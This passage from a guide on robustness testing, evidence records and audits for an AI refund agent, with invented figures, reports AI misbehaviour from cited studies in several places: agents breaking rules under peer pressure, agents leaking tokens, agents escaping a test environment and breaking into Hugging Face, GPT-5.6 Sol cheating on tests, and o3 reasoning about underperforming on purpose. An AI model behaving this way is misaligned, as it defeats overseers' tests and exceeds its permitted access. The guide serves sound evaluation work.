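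Teammates who argued for opening the folder made the agent more cautious, and violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Teammates who visibly changed their minds had the opposite effect, and violations rose from 44% of runs with no such teammates to 98% with eight. A tester who had tried only persuasion would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about teammates in general. The agent never gave a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations, so a developer could not have found peer influence by reading its explanations. The experiment used one model, and the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent was undecided at the start, which makes any influence look larger than it might be elsewhere.

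Laurmaa links the experiment to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the break-in was out of bounds but continued because, in its words, "task impossible, peers doing it".

Another experiment compared hostile partners with ordinary ones. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that testers gave agents built on nine models a secret access token and a software bug to fix. In return for help, 24 other AI agents on a forum demanded the token and asked each agent to run an installation script. In 181 trials, the agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. The control group makes the design useful because it separates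 the effect of pressure from the agents' normal carelessness. With about 20 trials per model, though, a ranking of the nine would be unreliable.

To measure how a failure spreads, the developer can plant one false message and count how many agents act on it and pass it on. If each agent that accepts the message passes it to 0.5 others on average, one planted error reaches an average of two agents, counting the first, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. At 0.9 the total is ten. At 1 or above, the error can keep spreading until no agents are left to reach or somebody stops it. Testing each agent alone would miss this, because the damage can build up along the chain even if each agent passes on only a few errors.

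### Simulated users

Each of these conversations needs someone to play the customer. If a member of staff spends six minutes on each one, 400 requests take 40 hours, and all 15 settings of the pairwise plan take 600 hours. A language model can play the customer in all of them overnight and repeat the same role whenever the agent changes. This makes it practical to test unusual combinations, several repetitions and whole populations of partners.

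Simulated customers aren't much like real ones, however. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

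This could hide the fault the refund developer is looking for. A helpful simulator might write "I bought it on 3 April" in its first message, so the agent would never have to rely on the ambiguous date in the database. A real customer who writes only "where is my money" leaves the agent to read the record. A simulator that seldom pushes back is also a poor stand-in for a customer who lies.

The choice of simulator can change results by more than the shop's margin. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also compared simulators with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated tests underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They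 were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a shop that relied on them might overlook poor service to those groups.

Such direct comparisons were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), and most concern ordinary customers, not cheats. Simulators are useful for comparing two versions of an agent if the simulator's quirks affect both versions equally. The developer can check this by having people play the customer in a random sample of the requests, with both versions, and seeing whether the difference between the versions is about the same as with the simulator. She needs to test with real customers to support a claim about how often they get the right decision.

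### What the developer can claim

No test of this kind shows that the refund agent can't be cheated. The developer could instead write (with invented results): "Thirty testers who knew the published refund policy each made up to 20 attempts, with at most 20 messages or one hour per attempt, and saw the outcome of each. None obtained an unauthorised refund from version 2.3. In the same week the agent decided 88% of 400 honest requests correctly." She would add the curve if anyone had succeeded, and she would list the attacks that nobody tried, such as instructions hidden in photographs. A claim with stated limits also fits Article 15(5), since Nolte and colleagues read it as not requiring complete protection.

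The second half of the claim concerns what happens when an attack works. Willison advises against using an agent wherever a successful injection could do irreversible damage, even though those 6,000 emails failed. The shop can follow this advice by holding each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. It can also limit the loss with ordinary software outside the model. As an invented example, the payment system might accept at most €50 per automatic refund and 20 refunds an hour, with staff reviewing the payments every four hours. An attacker who controls the agent completely could then take no more than 50 × 20 × 4 = €4,000 between reviews.

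This limit doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is, provided that he can't change the payment system and that staff recognise the false refunds. It is also easy to test. The developer replaces the agent with a short script that approves every request for the maximum amount, and checks that the payments stop where they should. She can then plant false refunds among genuine ones and measure how many the staff find.

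## Writing the record that supports the claim

The developer now has results from three runs of 400 honest requests, 500 attempts to cheat the agent, and a test of the payment limit (all figures for the agent are invented). The shop's accountant and the second shop, which is thinking of buying the agent, saw none of these tests, so both depend on what the developer writes down.

### What a reader can check

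The weakest record is an assertion, such as "the agent handles all common date formats", because the reader can only decide whether to trust the person who wrote it.

Readers can compare a summary score, such as "86.5% correct with the new database", with other scores, but they can't tell how it was produced. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. One result, listed as a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", actually comes from one category of MATH-500, a particular version of that test. They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the agent were missing every time. Some details may have been lost when the researchers gathered results from leaderboards, but a buyer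 who relies on those leaderboards doesn't have those details either.

With a full test record, readers can recompute the score, read the failures and look for requests that the developer left out, but they still have to trust that the developer recorded what happened.

Independent repetition removes much of that dependence, because another team runs the test and checks whether it gets a similar result. Such repetition is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and test had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 51.9% contained results that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. These differences don't show that anyone was wrong, since the threshold ignores chance variation and the organisations may have used different settings. Repeating a test also repeats any mistakes in it. If the clerk wrote down the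 wrong decision for 20 requests, every team that uses her answers will get the same misleading score.

A mathematical bound is logically the strongest record, but it may cover very little of what the reader wants to know. The proof about the 30-day rule, for example, would also hold for an agent that refused every honest customer. The developer therefore needs that proof, a full test record for the agent's other decisions and, if she can get it, a repetition by someone else.

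### What belongs in the evidence file

The evidence file is the collection of claims, plans, versions, raw results and decisions that support a robustness claim.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the equivalence margin, with the date the developer fixed them | To see that she didn't choose the margin to fit the results |
| Versions of the model, harness, test data and tools | A result for version 2.3 may not hold for version 2.4 |
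| Settings and random seeds | To rerun the test as closely as possible |
| Raw outputs and actions, with an identifier for each request | To rescore the results and compare conditions request by request |
| Scoring rules | The same outputs can produce different scores |
| Excluded cases and the reasons | Leaving out hard requests raises any score |
| Failures | To see who lost out and whether the mistakes have a common cause |
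| Deviations from the plan | To judge whether a change during the test favoured the agent |
| The decision, its date and its owner | Someone has to answer for accepting the remaining risk |

A date that the developer types herself proves little, because she could have typed it later. She can send the claim and the margin to the head of refunds before the first run, so that someone else holds a dated copy. Developers seldom make such commitments, or at least seldom publish them. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was always empty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out. The shop's developer could similarly write, "We will withdraw the claim if the interval extends below −5 points."

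A product name is not enough to identify a model. Reuel and colleagues describe how one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, though only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting tests of AI models, notes that new versions usually arrive within weeks. The developer should copy the exact identifier from the supplier's reply to each request, if the supplier provides one, because the model may change during a test.

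A random seed is the number from which software generates a sequence of random choices, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Reusing the seed can reproduce the order in which the harness sent the requests, but a rented model may still give different answers, which is a strong reason to keep the raw outputs. The three runs and the attacks produced 1,700 conversations. At 10 kilobytes each, they would take up 17 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video.

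Some of this material shouldn't be public. Honest requests contain names and addresses, which the developer can replace. Thieves could use a message that tricks the agent into paying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party. The shop could do the same with any attack that works.

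According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), developers who work on several projects at once often see documentation as time-consuming and optional. The harness can reduce the work by automatically saving the versions, settings, outputs and times. The developer then has to write only what the harness can't record, such as why she excluded a request.

### What Annex IV and AESIA leave out

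The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the full list of technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The refund agent's developer would need this documentation if she adapted the agent for loan applications.

The annex covers much of the table. It requires the versions of the system and its software, a description of the hardware, the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the robustness metrics and why they suit the system. Providers must also describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, and the version of a credit bureau's software agent would fit in that description. The people responsible must date and sign the test logs and reports.

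It doesn't expressly require a margin fixed before the test, a list of excluded cases or an account of deviations from the plan. A provider who chose the margin after seeing the results could still date and sign the report truthfully. The signature identifies the person responsible for the test report, who may not be the person who decided that the result was good enough for release. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* comes closer to identifying the decision-maker, because it suggests that government agencies log who modified a system, under what authority and why.

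In the documentation section of its robustness guide, AESIA adds that the provider should give minimum acceptable values for the robustness metrics, along with a way to alert a human operator or stop the system if it can't guarantee them. The provider should also document the permitted ranges of settings, inputs and outputs, the expected response time, and known conflicts between robustness and other aims such as privacy. For example, the refund agent might catch more liars if it could read each customer's past claims, but it would then process more personal data.

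The section is mainly for people who will operate the system and is less useful to an auditor. For example, a permitted range of settings doesn't show which values produced the reported result. AESIA asks for the evidence and results of new evaluations after each relevant change, but not specifically for raw outputs, excluded cases or the name of the person who accepted the result. It leaves how to organise the file to a separate guide. A provider who combines the two lists should still add the equivalence margin with its date, the exclusions, the deviations and the person responsible for the decision.

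### One set of runs, three results

Scoring rules can matter more than anything else in the record. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, set out to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer, and in others it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests.

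| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but a reader who saw only "71 hours" couldn't know that.

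METR also discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve its post. It reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evidence file should likewise name anyone who could have blocked a result.

The same problem can arise even if the refund agent doesn't cheat. Suppose a later version decides 330 of the 400 requests correctly, gets 30 wrong and passes 40 to staff. Its success rate is 82.5% if handovers count as failures, 91.7% if the developer leaves them out and 92.5% if they count as successes. Version 2.3 scored 88% on the old database, so the new version is anywhere from 5.5 points worse to 4.5 points better, depending on the rule. The developer has to choose the rule before the test, and a reader who prefers another rule can apply it to the raw outputs.

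### From evidence to an argument

A file can contain all these items without explaining why they support the claim. An assurance case provides that explanation through a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. The form engineers know best is the safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that most such arguments are inductive, so good evidence makes the claim more probable but doesn't prove it.

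These cases sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for advanced AI that claims a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and presents evidence, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. The refund developer would make the same mistake if she wrote "the agent works with the new database" and put "86.5%" underneath. She has to explain why 400 test requests are informative about the requests customers will send next month.

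Her case needs separate branches for ordinary changes and for attacks, because the overall claim holds only if both branches hold, and a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in the other.

| | Ordinary changes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new database changes the success rate by less than 5 points | Fewer than one in ten dishonest customers like the testers could get an unauthorised refund, and an attacker could take at most €4,000 between reviews |
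| Argument | The requests resemble real ones and only the database changed, so the measured difference is a fair estimate of the difference in use | Testers with a stated budget searched for a way in and failed. If someone else succeeds, the payment system limits the loss |
| Evidence | Paired results for 400 requests, with a 90% interval from −4.3 to +1.3 points | No success by 30 testers in 500 attempts, and a script that confirmed the payment limit |
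| Assumptions | The mix of requests and the supplier's model stay the same | Customers haven't seen the agent's instructions, and staff recognise false refunds |
| Reasons for doubt | The success rate fell by 6.9 points on dates with two valid readings | Nobody tried instructions hidden in photographs |

The payment limit is in the second branch because a good case should draw on design decisions as well as tests. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced risks throughout development, not merely because the planes didn't crash during testing.

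Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about the system separate from arguments about how far to trust the evidence. For example, the clerk wrote the correct decisions without seeing the agent's answers, which is a reason to trust the 400 results. This belongs in a note attached to the results, so that it doesn't distract from the main argument.

### Writing down the case against

People who set out to argue that a system works tend to look for evidence that it does. This is the main criticism of assurance cases, and the best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Hawkins quotes the review's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper care. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management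 in the oil and gas industry* page describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the use of safety cases, call this risk credible but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only after a system is finished.

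Hawkins's remedy is to make the developer challenge her own argument at every step, before an outside reviewer sees it. He distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the conclusion is false. The 6.9-point drop on ambiguous dates would rebut a claim that the agent reads every date correctly. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for the conclusion without showing that it is false. For example, the 400 requests might come mostly from clothes buyers, while the shop is about to start selling electronics.

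The developer can answer a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the system or the argument, or by giving reasons to trust the disputed evidence. If the answer depends on how people use the system, she can either specify what users have to do or monitor for the problem after release. In Hawkins's worked example of an insulin pump, the list of hazards covered blood sugar and infection but not allergic reactions to the pump's materials. Experience with earlier pumps exposed the gap, so the hazard was added to the list and the case had to support a new claim.

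He advises keeping answered challenges on file so that a later reader can tell whether the developer considered a problem and solved it or never thought of it. He would keep them in a separate view so that they don't bury the main argument.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a template for such records in *Defeater Cards*. A defeater is a reason to doubt an assurance case. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and organized the card around what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer responds. One card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that extra sensors make detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. The card reports that this affected 15% of test missions, describes a partial remedy and the remaining risk, and marks the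 doubt as open.

This is much more useful than many of the doubts Gohar and colleagues found in the literature, which amounted to "unless it doesn't work". They have tried the cards in only two case studies and haven't yet tested them with users, so it is uncertain how much the cards improve reviews. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author lists many minor doubts and omits the serious one. The shop can make this harder by having its fraud team write some of the doubts, since that team has to deal with the consequences if the agent pays liars.

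### A specimen entry

Developers often publish a model card, a short description of a model's uses, performance and limits. A typical sentence about robustness might read: "Extensive testing shows that the refund agent performs reliably across a wide range of real-world conditions and resists manipulation." This sentence gives no version, condition, number or attacker, so no observation could prove it false. The developer could replace it with the entry below, in which all details are invented.

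| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Refund agent 2.3 gives equivalent results with the old and new order databases. Fixed on 3 June 2026; the head of refunds holds a copy |
| Margin | Success rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, the point at which extra errors would cancel the new database's savings. No unauthorised refunds in either condition |
| Versions | Agent 2.3, released 1 June; supplier's model of 12 May; harness 1.8; test set 6; courier's agent 4.1 |
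| Settings | Temperature 0; order of requests set by seed 2718; the supplier offers no seed for the model |
| Scoring | A success is the right decision and the right amount. A handover to staff is a failure. A clerk wrote the answers before the first run |
| Honest requests, 8–12 June | 326 succeeded with both databases, 26 only with the old, 20 only with the new, 28 with neither. Change: −1.5 points, 90% interval −4.3 to +1.3. No unauthorised refunds. Two runs with the old database differed on 36 requests |
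| Attacks, 8–12 June | 30 testers who knew the published policy made 500 attempts, half with each database. Limits: 20 attempts per tester, and 20 messages or one hour per attempt. They saw each outcome. No unauthorised refunds |
| Excluded | 12 requests, removed on 5 June because two clerks disagreed about the right decision |
| Deviations | The new database failed for 40 minutes on 9 June. We reran 31 requests in both conditions and kept the first results |
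| Failures and doubts | Success fell by 6.9 points on the 144 purchase dates with two valid readings: open. Instructions hidden in photographs: not tested |
| Decision | Head of refunds, 15 June: claim accepted for the overall success rate. Staff decide requests with ambiguous dates until a corrected version passes the same test |
| Raw outputs | 1,700 conversations, plus the 31 first results, in the project archive |

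A reader can use this entry to challenge the claim, since they might suspect that the 12 excluded requests were the hardest. If all 12 had succeeded with the old database and failed with the new one, the drop would have been 4.4 points, with an interval from −7.4 to −1.3, and the claim would have failed. The developer can check this in a few minutes by sending the 12 requests to both databases and comparing the agent's decisions.

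## Auditing the record

The second shop is thinking of buying the refund agent and hires an auditor to check the developer's evidence file (all figures for the audit are invented). He reads the claim before the results, because even a flawless test is of little use to a shop whose customers differ from those in the test.

### Does the claim fit, and did the margin come first?

Two thirds of the second shop's requests concern electronics, compared with a third of those in the test (about 133 of 400). The file can't rule out that the overall drop of 1.5 percentage points combines an eight-point drop on electronics with a rise of just under two points on clothing. If outcomes flip equally often for both kinds of goods, the 90% interval for 133 requests extends 4.8 points on either side of the measured difference, so even a measured drop of half a point would put the end of the interval beyond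 the five-point margin.

The margin may not suit the second shop either. If a mistake about a laptop costs €20 instead of €8, the margin should be two points, and an interval that reaches −4.3 doesn't show equivalence at that margin.

Next the auditor checks when the developer fixed the margin. According to the file, this was on 3 June, five days before the first run, and the head of refunds holds a copy. The auditor asks the head of refunds directly for that copy and compares its date with the mail server's record. The developer could still have run unrecorded tests before 3 June, so the auditor also asks for the model supplier's usage records. If they list 800 more conversations than the file contains, someone may have run the 400 requests two more times. The reason may be harmless, such as a trial of the harness, but the developer has to give it.

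In *AI Auditing* (2023), a checklist for the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell asks whether a digital signature covers the code and files of each version, which would expose later alterations. She also asks whether the developer has set a threshold for how far results may deviate when the inputs are identical or similar. An auditor of an equivalence claim should also ask when the threshold was set, since a developer who set it after the test could still answer yes to her question.

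### Tracing results to the logs

The auditor then picks records at random and compares each with the raw conversation and the payment log. He draws the random numbers himself so nobody can alter the chosen records first.

Suppose an auditor checks 59 records chosen at random and finds no errors. If 5% of all records were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the records are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 records with no errors. If one of the 59 is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%, and the auditor has to find out whether the cause is a single slip or a fault that affects other records.

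A limit of 5% is too loose for this claim. If just three requests listed in the file as successes with both databases had actually failed with month-first dates, the interval would reach −5.1 and the claim would no longer hold. A random sample of 59 of the 400 requests would include at least one of those three only 38% of the time. The auditor should therefore use a short program to rescore all 800 decisions against the clerk's answers, and should read the 59 conversations for things the program can't judge.

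One of these is whether the agent reached the right answer legitimately. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes web-browsing agents that found a test's dataset online and copied the answers. If the refund agent similarly copied staff decisions from the new database, its high score would not show how well it handles new requests.

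An auditor who starts from the file can't detect a run that the developer deleted. The auditor therefore also picks payments from the test payment system's own log and looks for each one in the file.

### Repeating a test whose results vary

When the auditor sends the 400 requests to the new database again, the number of successes will probably differ from 346. Two unchanged runs differed on 36 requests, so the difference between their totals has a standard error of about √36 = 6 requests. If the agent's results vary as much with month-first dates, about 95% of repeat runs will give between 334 and 358 successes. The auditor should write down this range before he starts.

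A result of 325 would mean that something is different, though not necessarily that the developer lied. The supplier may have updated the model since June. If nobody can restore the old version, the auditor has failed to confirm the result but has not shown it to be false.

An auditor can check the record by repeating the old requests, but needs new requests to test the claim. Even if the true drop is exactly 1.5 points, a comparison of the two databases on 400 new requests will demonstrate equivalence only about two times in three. One failure on new requests is therefore weak evidence against the developer, and combining the old and new results is better than replacing the old results with the new ones.

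To recheck the attacks, the auditor needs new testers, since the old attempts have already failed. If ten more testers of similar skill also fail on the same budget, the upper limit on the share of comparable attackers who would succeed falls from 9.5% to 7.2%.

### Conditions the developer hasn't seen

The auditor can check whether the developer has tuned the agent to her own 400 requests by writing 400 new ones of the same kind and keeping them secret until the developer has frozen the version. If the agent gets 88% of the old requests right and 81% of the new ones, the gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

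The auditor should also check how strong each disturbance was. The agent's score did not drop when customers mistyped 2% of characters, but it fell seven points at 15%. A report that stopped at 2% would be accurate but misleading if many of the second shop's customers type on their phones while walking. The auditor can measure the rate of typing errors in last month's messages and test at that rate and above.

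Only failures inside the operating domain count against the claim, so a failure in Polish wouldn't refute a claim about English.

### Failures and exclusions

The auditor runs the 12 excluded requests in both conditions. If the agent makes the same decision on each request every time, excluding them can't have hidden a drop, whichever clerk was right.

The auditor then reads the failures, since agents with similar scores can fail in different ways. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks from tau-bench's airline tests in which a simulated customer presses for something the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo reliably solved about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. A business with dishonest customers would want to know this before choosing between the two models.

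The table lists common faults in evidence and the direction in which each one pushes the result.

| Fault | Measured success rate | Apparent difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The tester tries only mild disturbances | Too high under the change | Too small |
| An average covers a failing group | Correct overall, too high for that group | Too small for that group |
| The developer tuned the agent on the test conditions | Too high | Usually too small |
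| Some tasks are impossible | Too low | Too small |
| The grader makes random mistakes | Too low if the agent usually succeeds | Too small, with extra outcome flips |
| The agent recognises the test | Too high if it behaves better, too low if it holds back | Either way |

Most of these faults make two conditions look more alike than they are, so they should worry an auditor of an equivalence claim more than someone looking for a difference.

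### Faulty tasks

An impossible task fails in both conditions, so it can't reveal a change. Suppose 24 of 50 tasks are impossible and an agent's success rate on the other 26 falls from 80% to 70%. Over all 50 tasks, its success rate falls from 41.6% to 36.4%, a drop of 5.2 points instead of 10.

A real case is similar to this example. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in tau-bench's answer key. One airline answer required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, which the customer didn't want. Kirgis and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as flagged in *SABER*, leaving the 26 in Princeton University's reliability results. Not every flagged task was impossible, but correcting the faults changed a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by 51.3% to 45.3% on the original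 airline tasks, but GPT-5 led by 78.9% to 72.1% on the corrected version.

Finding the faults involves judgement. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the same 50 tasks themselves and flagged 25, 20 of which were also on the earlier list. Removing their 25 raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. But they began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and their instructions to the AI models that helped them covered only failed runs. This method finds unfair failures but misses undeserved successes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, shows that both occur. Repairing invalid tasks raised strong models' scores, while correcting a scoring fault showed that the original had inflated some models' scores.

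How a tester repairs a faulty task also matters. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes corrections to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that use a computer's command line. In 16 of the corrected tasks, the instructions and the test disagreed. A tester can rewrite the instructions to match the test, but the new instructions may give away part of the solution. Relaxing the test to accept any correct solution leaves the task as hard as before. If the refund developer repairs a request, she has to run the repaired version in both conditions.

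### Unreliable graders

Automated graders can fail a correct answer even when the task is sound. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the others. The agent carried out every action correctly and answered $708, but the grader checked the reply for "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a test of office tasks, reports a formatting fault that caused agents to fail all ten email tasks if they copied the message faithfully.

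AI models used as graders make less predictable mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty tau-bench tasks, it flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that people had identified and 12 that they considered sound. Such a model is useful for narrowing a search, as long as a person makes the final decision.

The auditor should regrade a random sample of successes as well as failures. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time at random, a true drop of ten points will appear as eight. A grader that scores long replies higher is worse, because a change that makes the agent wordier will look like an improvement.

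### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better or worse than it does with customers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score didn't reflect its earlier reasoning. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

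To check whether the agent behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test, the auditor can send the same requests in two forms. In the test-like form, the customers have names like "Test User 17", the order numbers run in sequence and all the messages arrive at three in the morning. In the realistic form, the names, order numbers and timing resemble ordinary traffic. If the agent breaks the refund policy once in 400 test-like conversations and 14 times in 400 realistic ones, the developer's results are too favourable.

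Finding no difference is less informative, because the agent may have recognised both forms as tests. The auditor can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

### What each kind of access allows

The auditor can't do all this work through the chat window. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, and white-box access adds everything. De facto white-box access lets the evaluator run any analysis but not copy the model. Access to the developer's logs is separate, and is often more important for an audit of past results.

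| Access | What the auditor can check | What he can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Interface alone | How the agent handles repeated requests, new conditions and attacks now | Whether the recorded results are genuine and complete |
| Interface and logs | Whether results match what happened, how the agent reached them, and which cases are missing | Whether the model has a hidden fault that no test triggered |
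| Model internals as well | Which parts of an input influenced a decision, and signs of a planted trigger phrase | How the whole system behaves in the shop |

Tlaie and Farrell argue that outside evaluators usually have too little access, because tests of inputs and outputs can't cover everything a model might do. They are right about planted triggers, since a tester is unlikely to guess a secret phrase. They also acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently depending on the application. The claim about refunds concerns decisions in one application, so the auditor will usually learn more from logs and a working copy of the agent than from the model's internal values. The developer rents the model and can't give him access to those values anyway.

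### Independence and payment

An auditor inside the developer's company would probably understand the system better than an outside auditor would. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state appoints.

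If the developer pays an external auditor, the auditor has a reason to please a client who might hire him again. If the second shop pays, it may hope for a list of faults it can use to negotiate a lower price. The parties can reduce both pressures by agreeing in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on the conclusion and by letting the auditor choose his own samples. He should state in his opinion who paid him.

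### A small trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed and tried out a complete procedure for outside reviewers. They use "assurance" to mean a review of both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, preferably from the planning stage onwards. They began with five requirements for the procedure: it should cover process and outcomes, include every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, recommend improvements, and have evidence that it works.

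The result has four parts. A table lists who is responsible for what at each stage, and a set of interview questions covers each role. A scoring grid rates each aspect of the system from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome. The reviewer then uses a report template to give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which usefully separates a system that failed from one that the reviewer couldn't examine.

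Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to two systems. The first had labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down, and the second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

The interviews uncovered problems. The document system's designer said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. The experts mostly considered the procedure thorough and easy to learn, though one called it too general and three thought reviewers could make mistakes with it. Some interviewees without technical training struggled with the questions. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation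 they had worked with agreeing to an outside review.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues emphasise. They ran both trials themselves and found the experts through personal contacts and recommendations. They had also designed the scoring grid using interviews about the document system, so applying the grid to that system was not an independent test. Most importantly for robustness, they collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. The trials therefore show that interviews can reveal poor planning, but not that the procedure would detect a refund agent that misreads dates. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

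### Supported, refuted or not shown

The auditor ends by giving a separate opinion on each claim. A claim is supported if the evidence meets the standard the developer set in advance and passes the auditor's checks. It is refuted if reliable evidence contradicts it, and not shown if the evidence is too weak or too hard to access for the auditor to decide.

| Claim about version 2.3 | Conclusion | Reason |
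|---|---|---|
| At the first shop, the overall success rates with the two databases differ by less than 5 points | Supported | The interval lies inside the margin, the margin came first, all 800 scores are correct and the repetition gave 341 successes |
| The agent reads every month-first date correctly | Refuted | In several logs it counted 37 days instead of seven |
| The two success rates differ by less than 2 points for electronics | Not shown | The test included only 133 such requests |
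| No customer can obtain an unauthorised refund | Not shown | Forty testers failed, but nobody tried instructions hidden in photographs |

One verified counterexample refutes a claim about every date. A claim about an average is harder to refute because the whole interval has to lie outside the margin. Some claims, such as the last one in the table, can be refuted but never fully supported, because a new attack could succeed however many have failed.

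The auditor also has to word "not shown" carefully. A clear version would be "The test included too few electronics requests to tell whether the new date format affects them." "We found no evidence of a problem with electronics" would also be true, but a busy manager could easily read it as approval. The opinion should also give the version, the dates of the audit, the access he had and the checks he couldn't carry out.

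The second shop can then decide what to do about the gap. Even if the date format makes no difference, the developer would need to test about 3,100 electronics requests with both databases to have a 90% chance of showing equivalence within a two-point margin. The agent could process them in less than a day, but clerks would first have to write the correct answer to each. The shop may prefer to let its staff decide electronics claims and use the agent for the rest.

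## Keeping the record valid after release

The auditor's opinion covers version 2.3 of the refund agent (all figures for the agent are invented) on the dates he examined it. By the following spring, the shop may use a newer model, sell to other customers and face new tricks. Some changes happen without notice. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that a hosted model can stay fast and available while its answers change, and that earlier safety tests may then no longer apply.

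The record therefore needs an expiry rule. The developer could write that the June results remain valid for version 2.3 until 15 December or until one of the events below occurs, whichever comes first.

### When to test again

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
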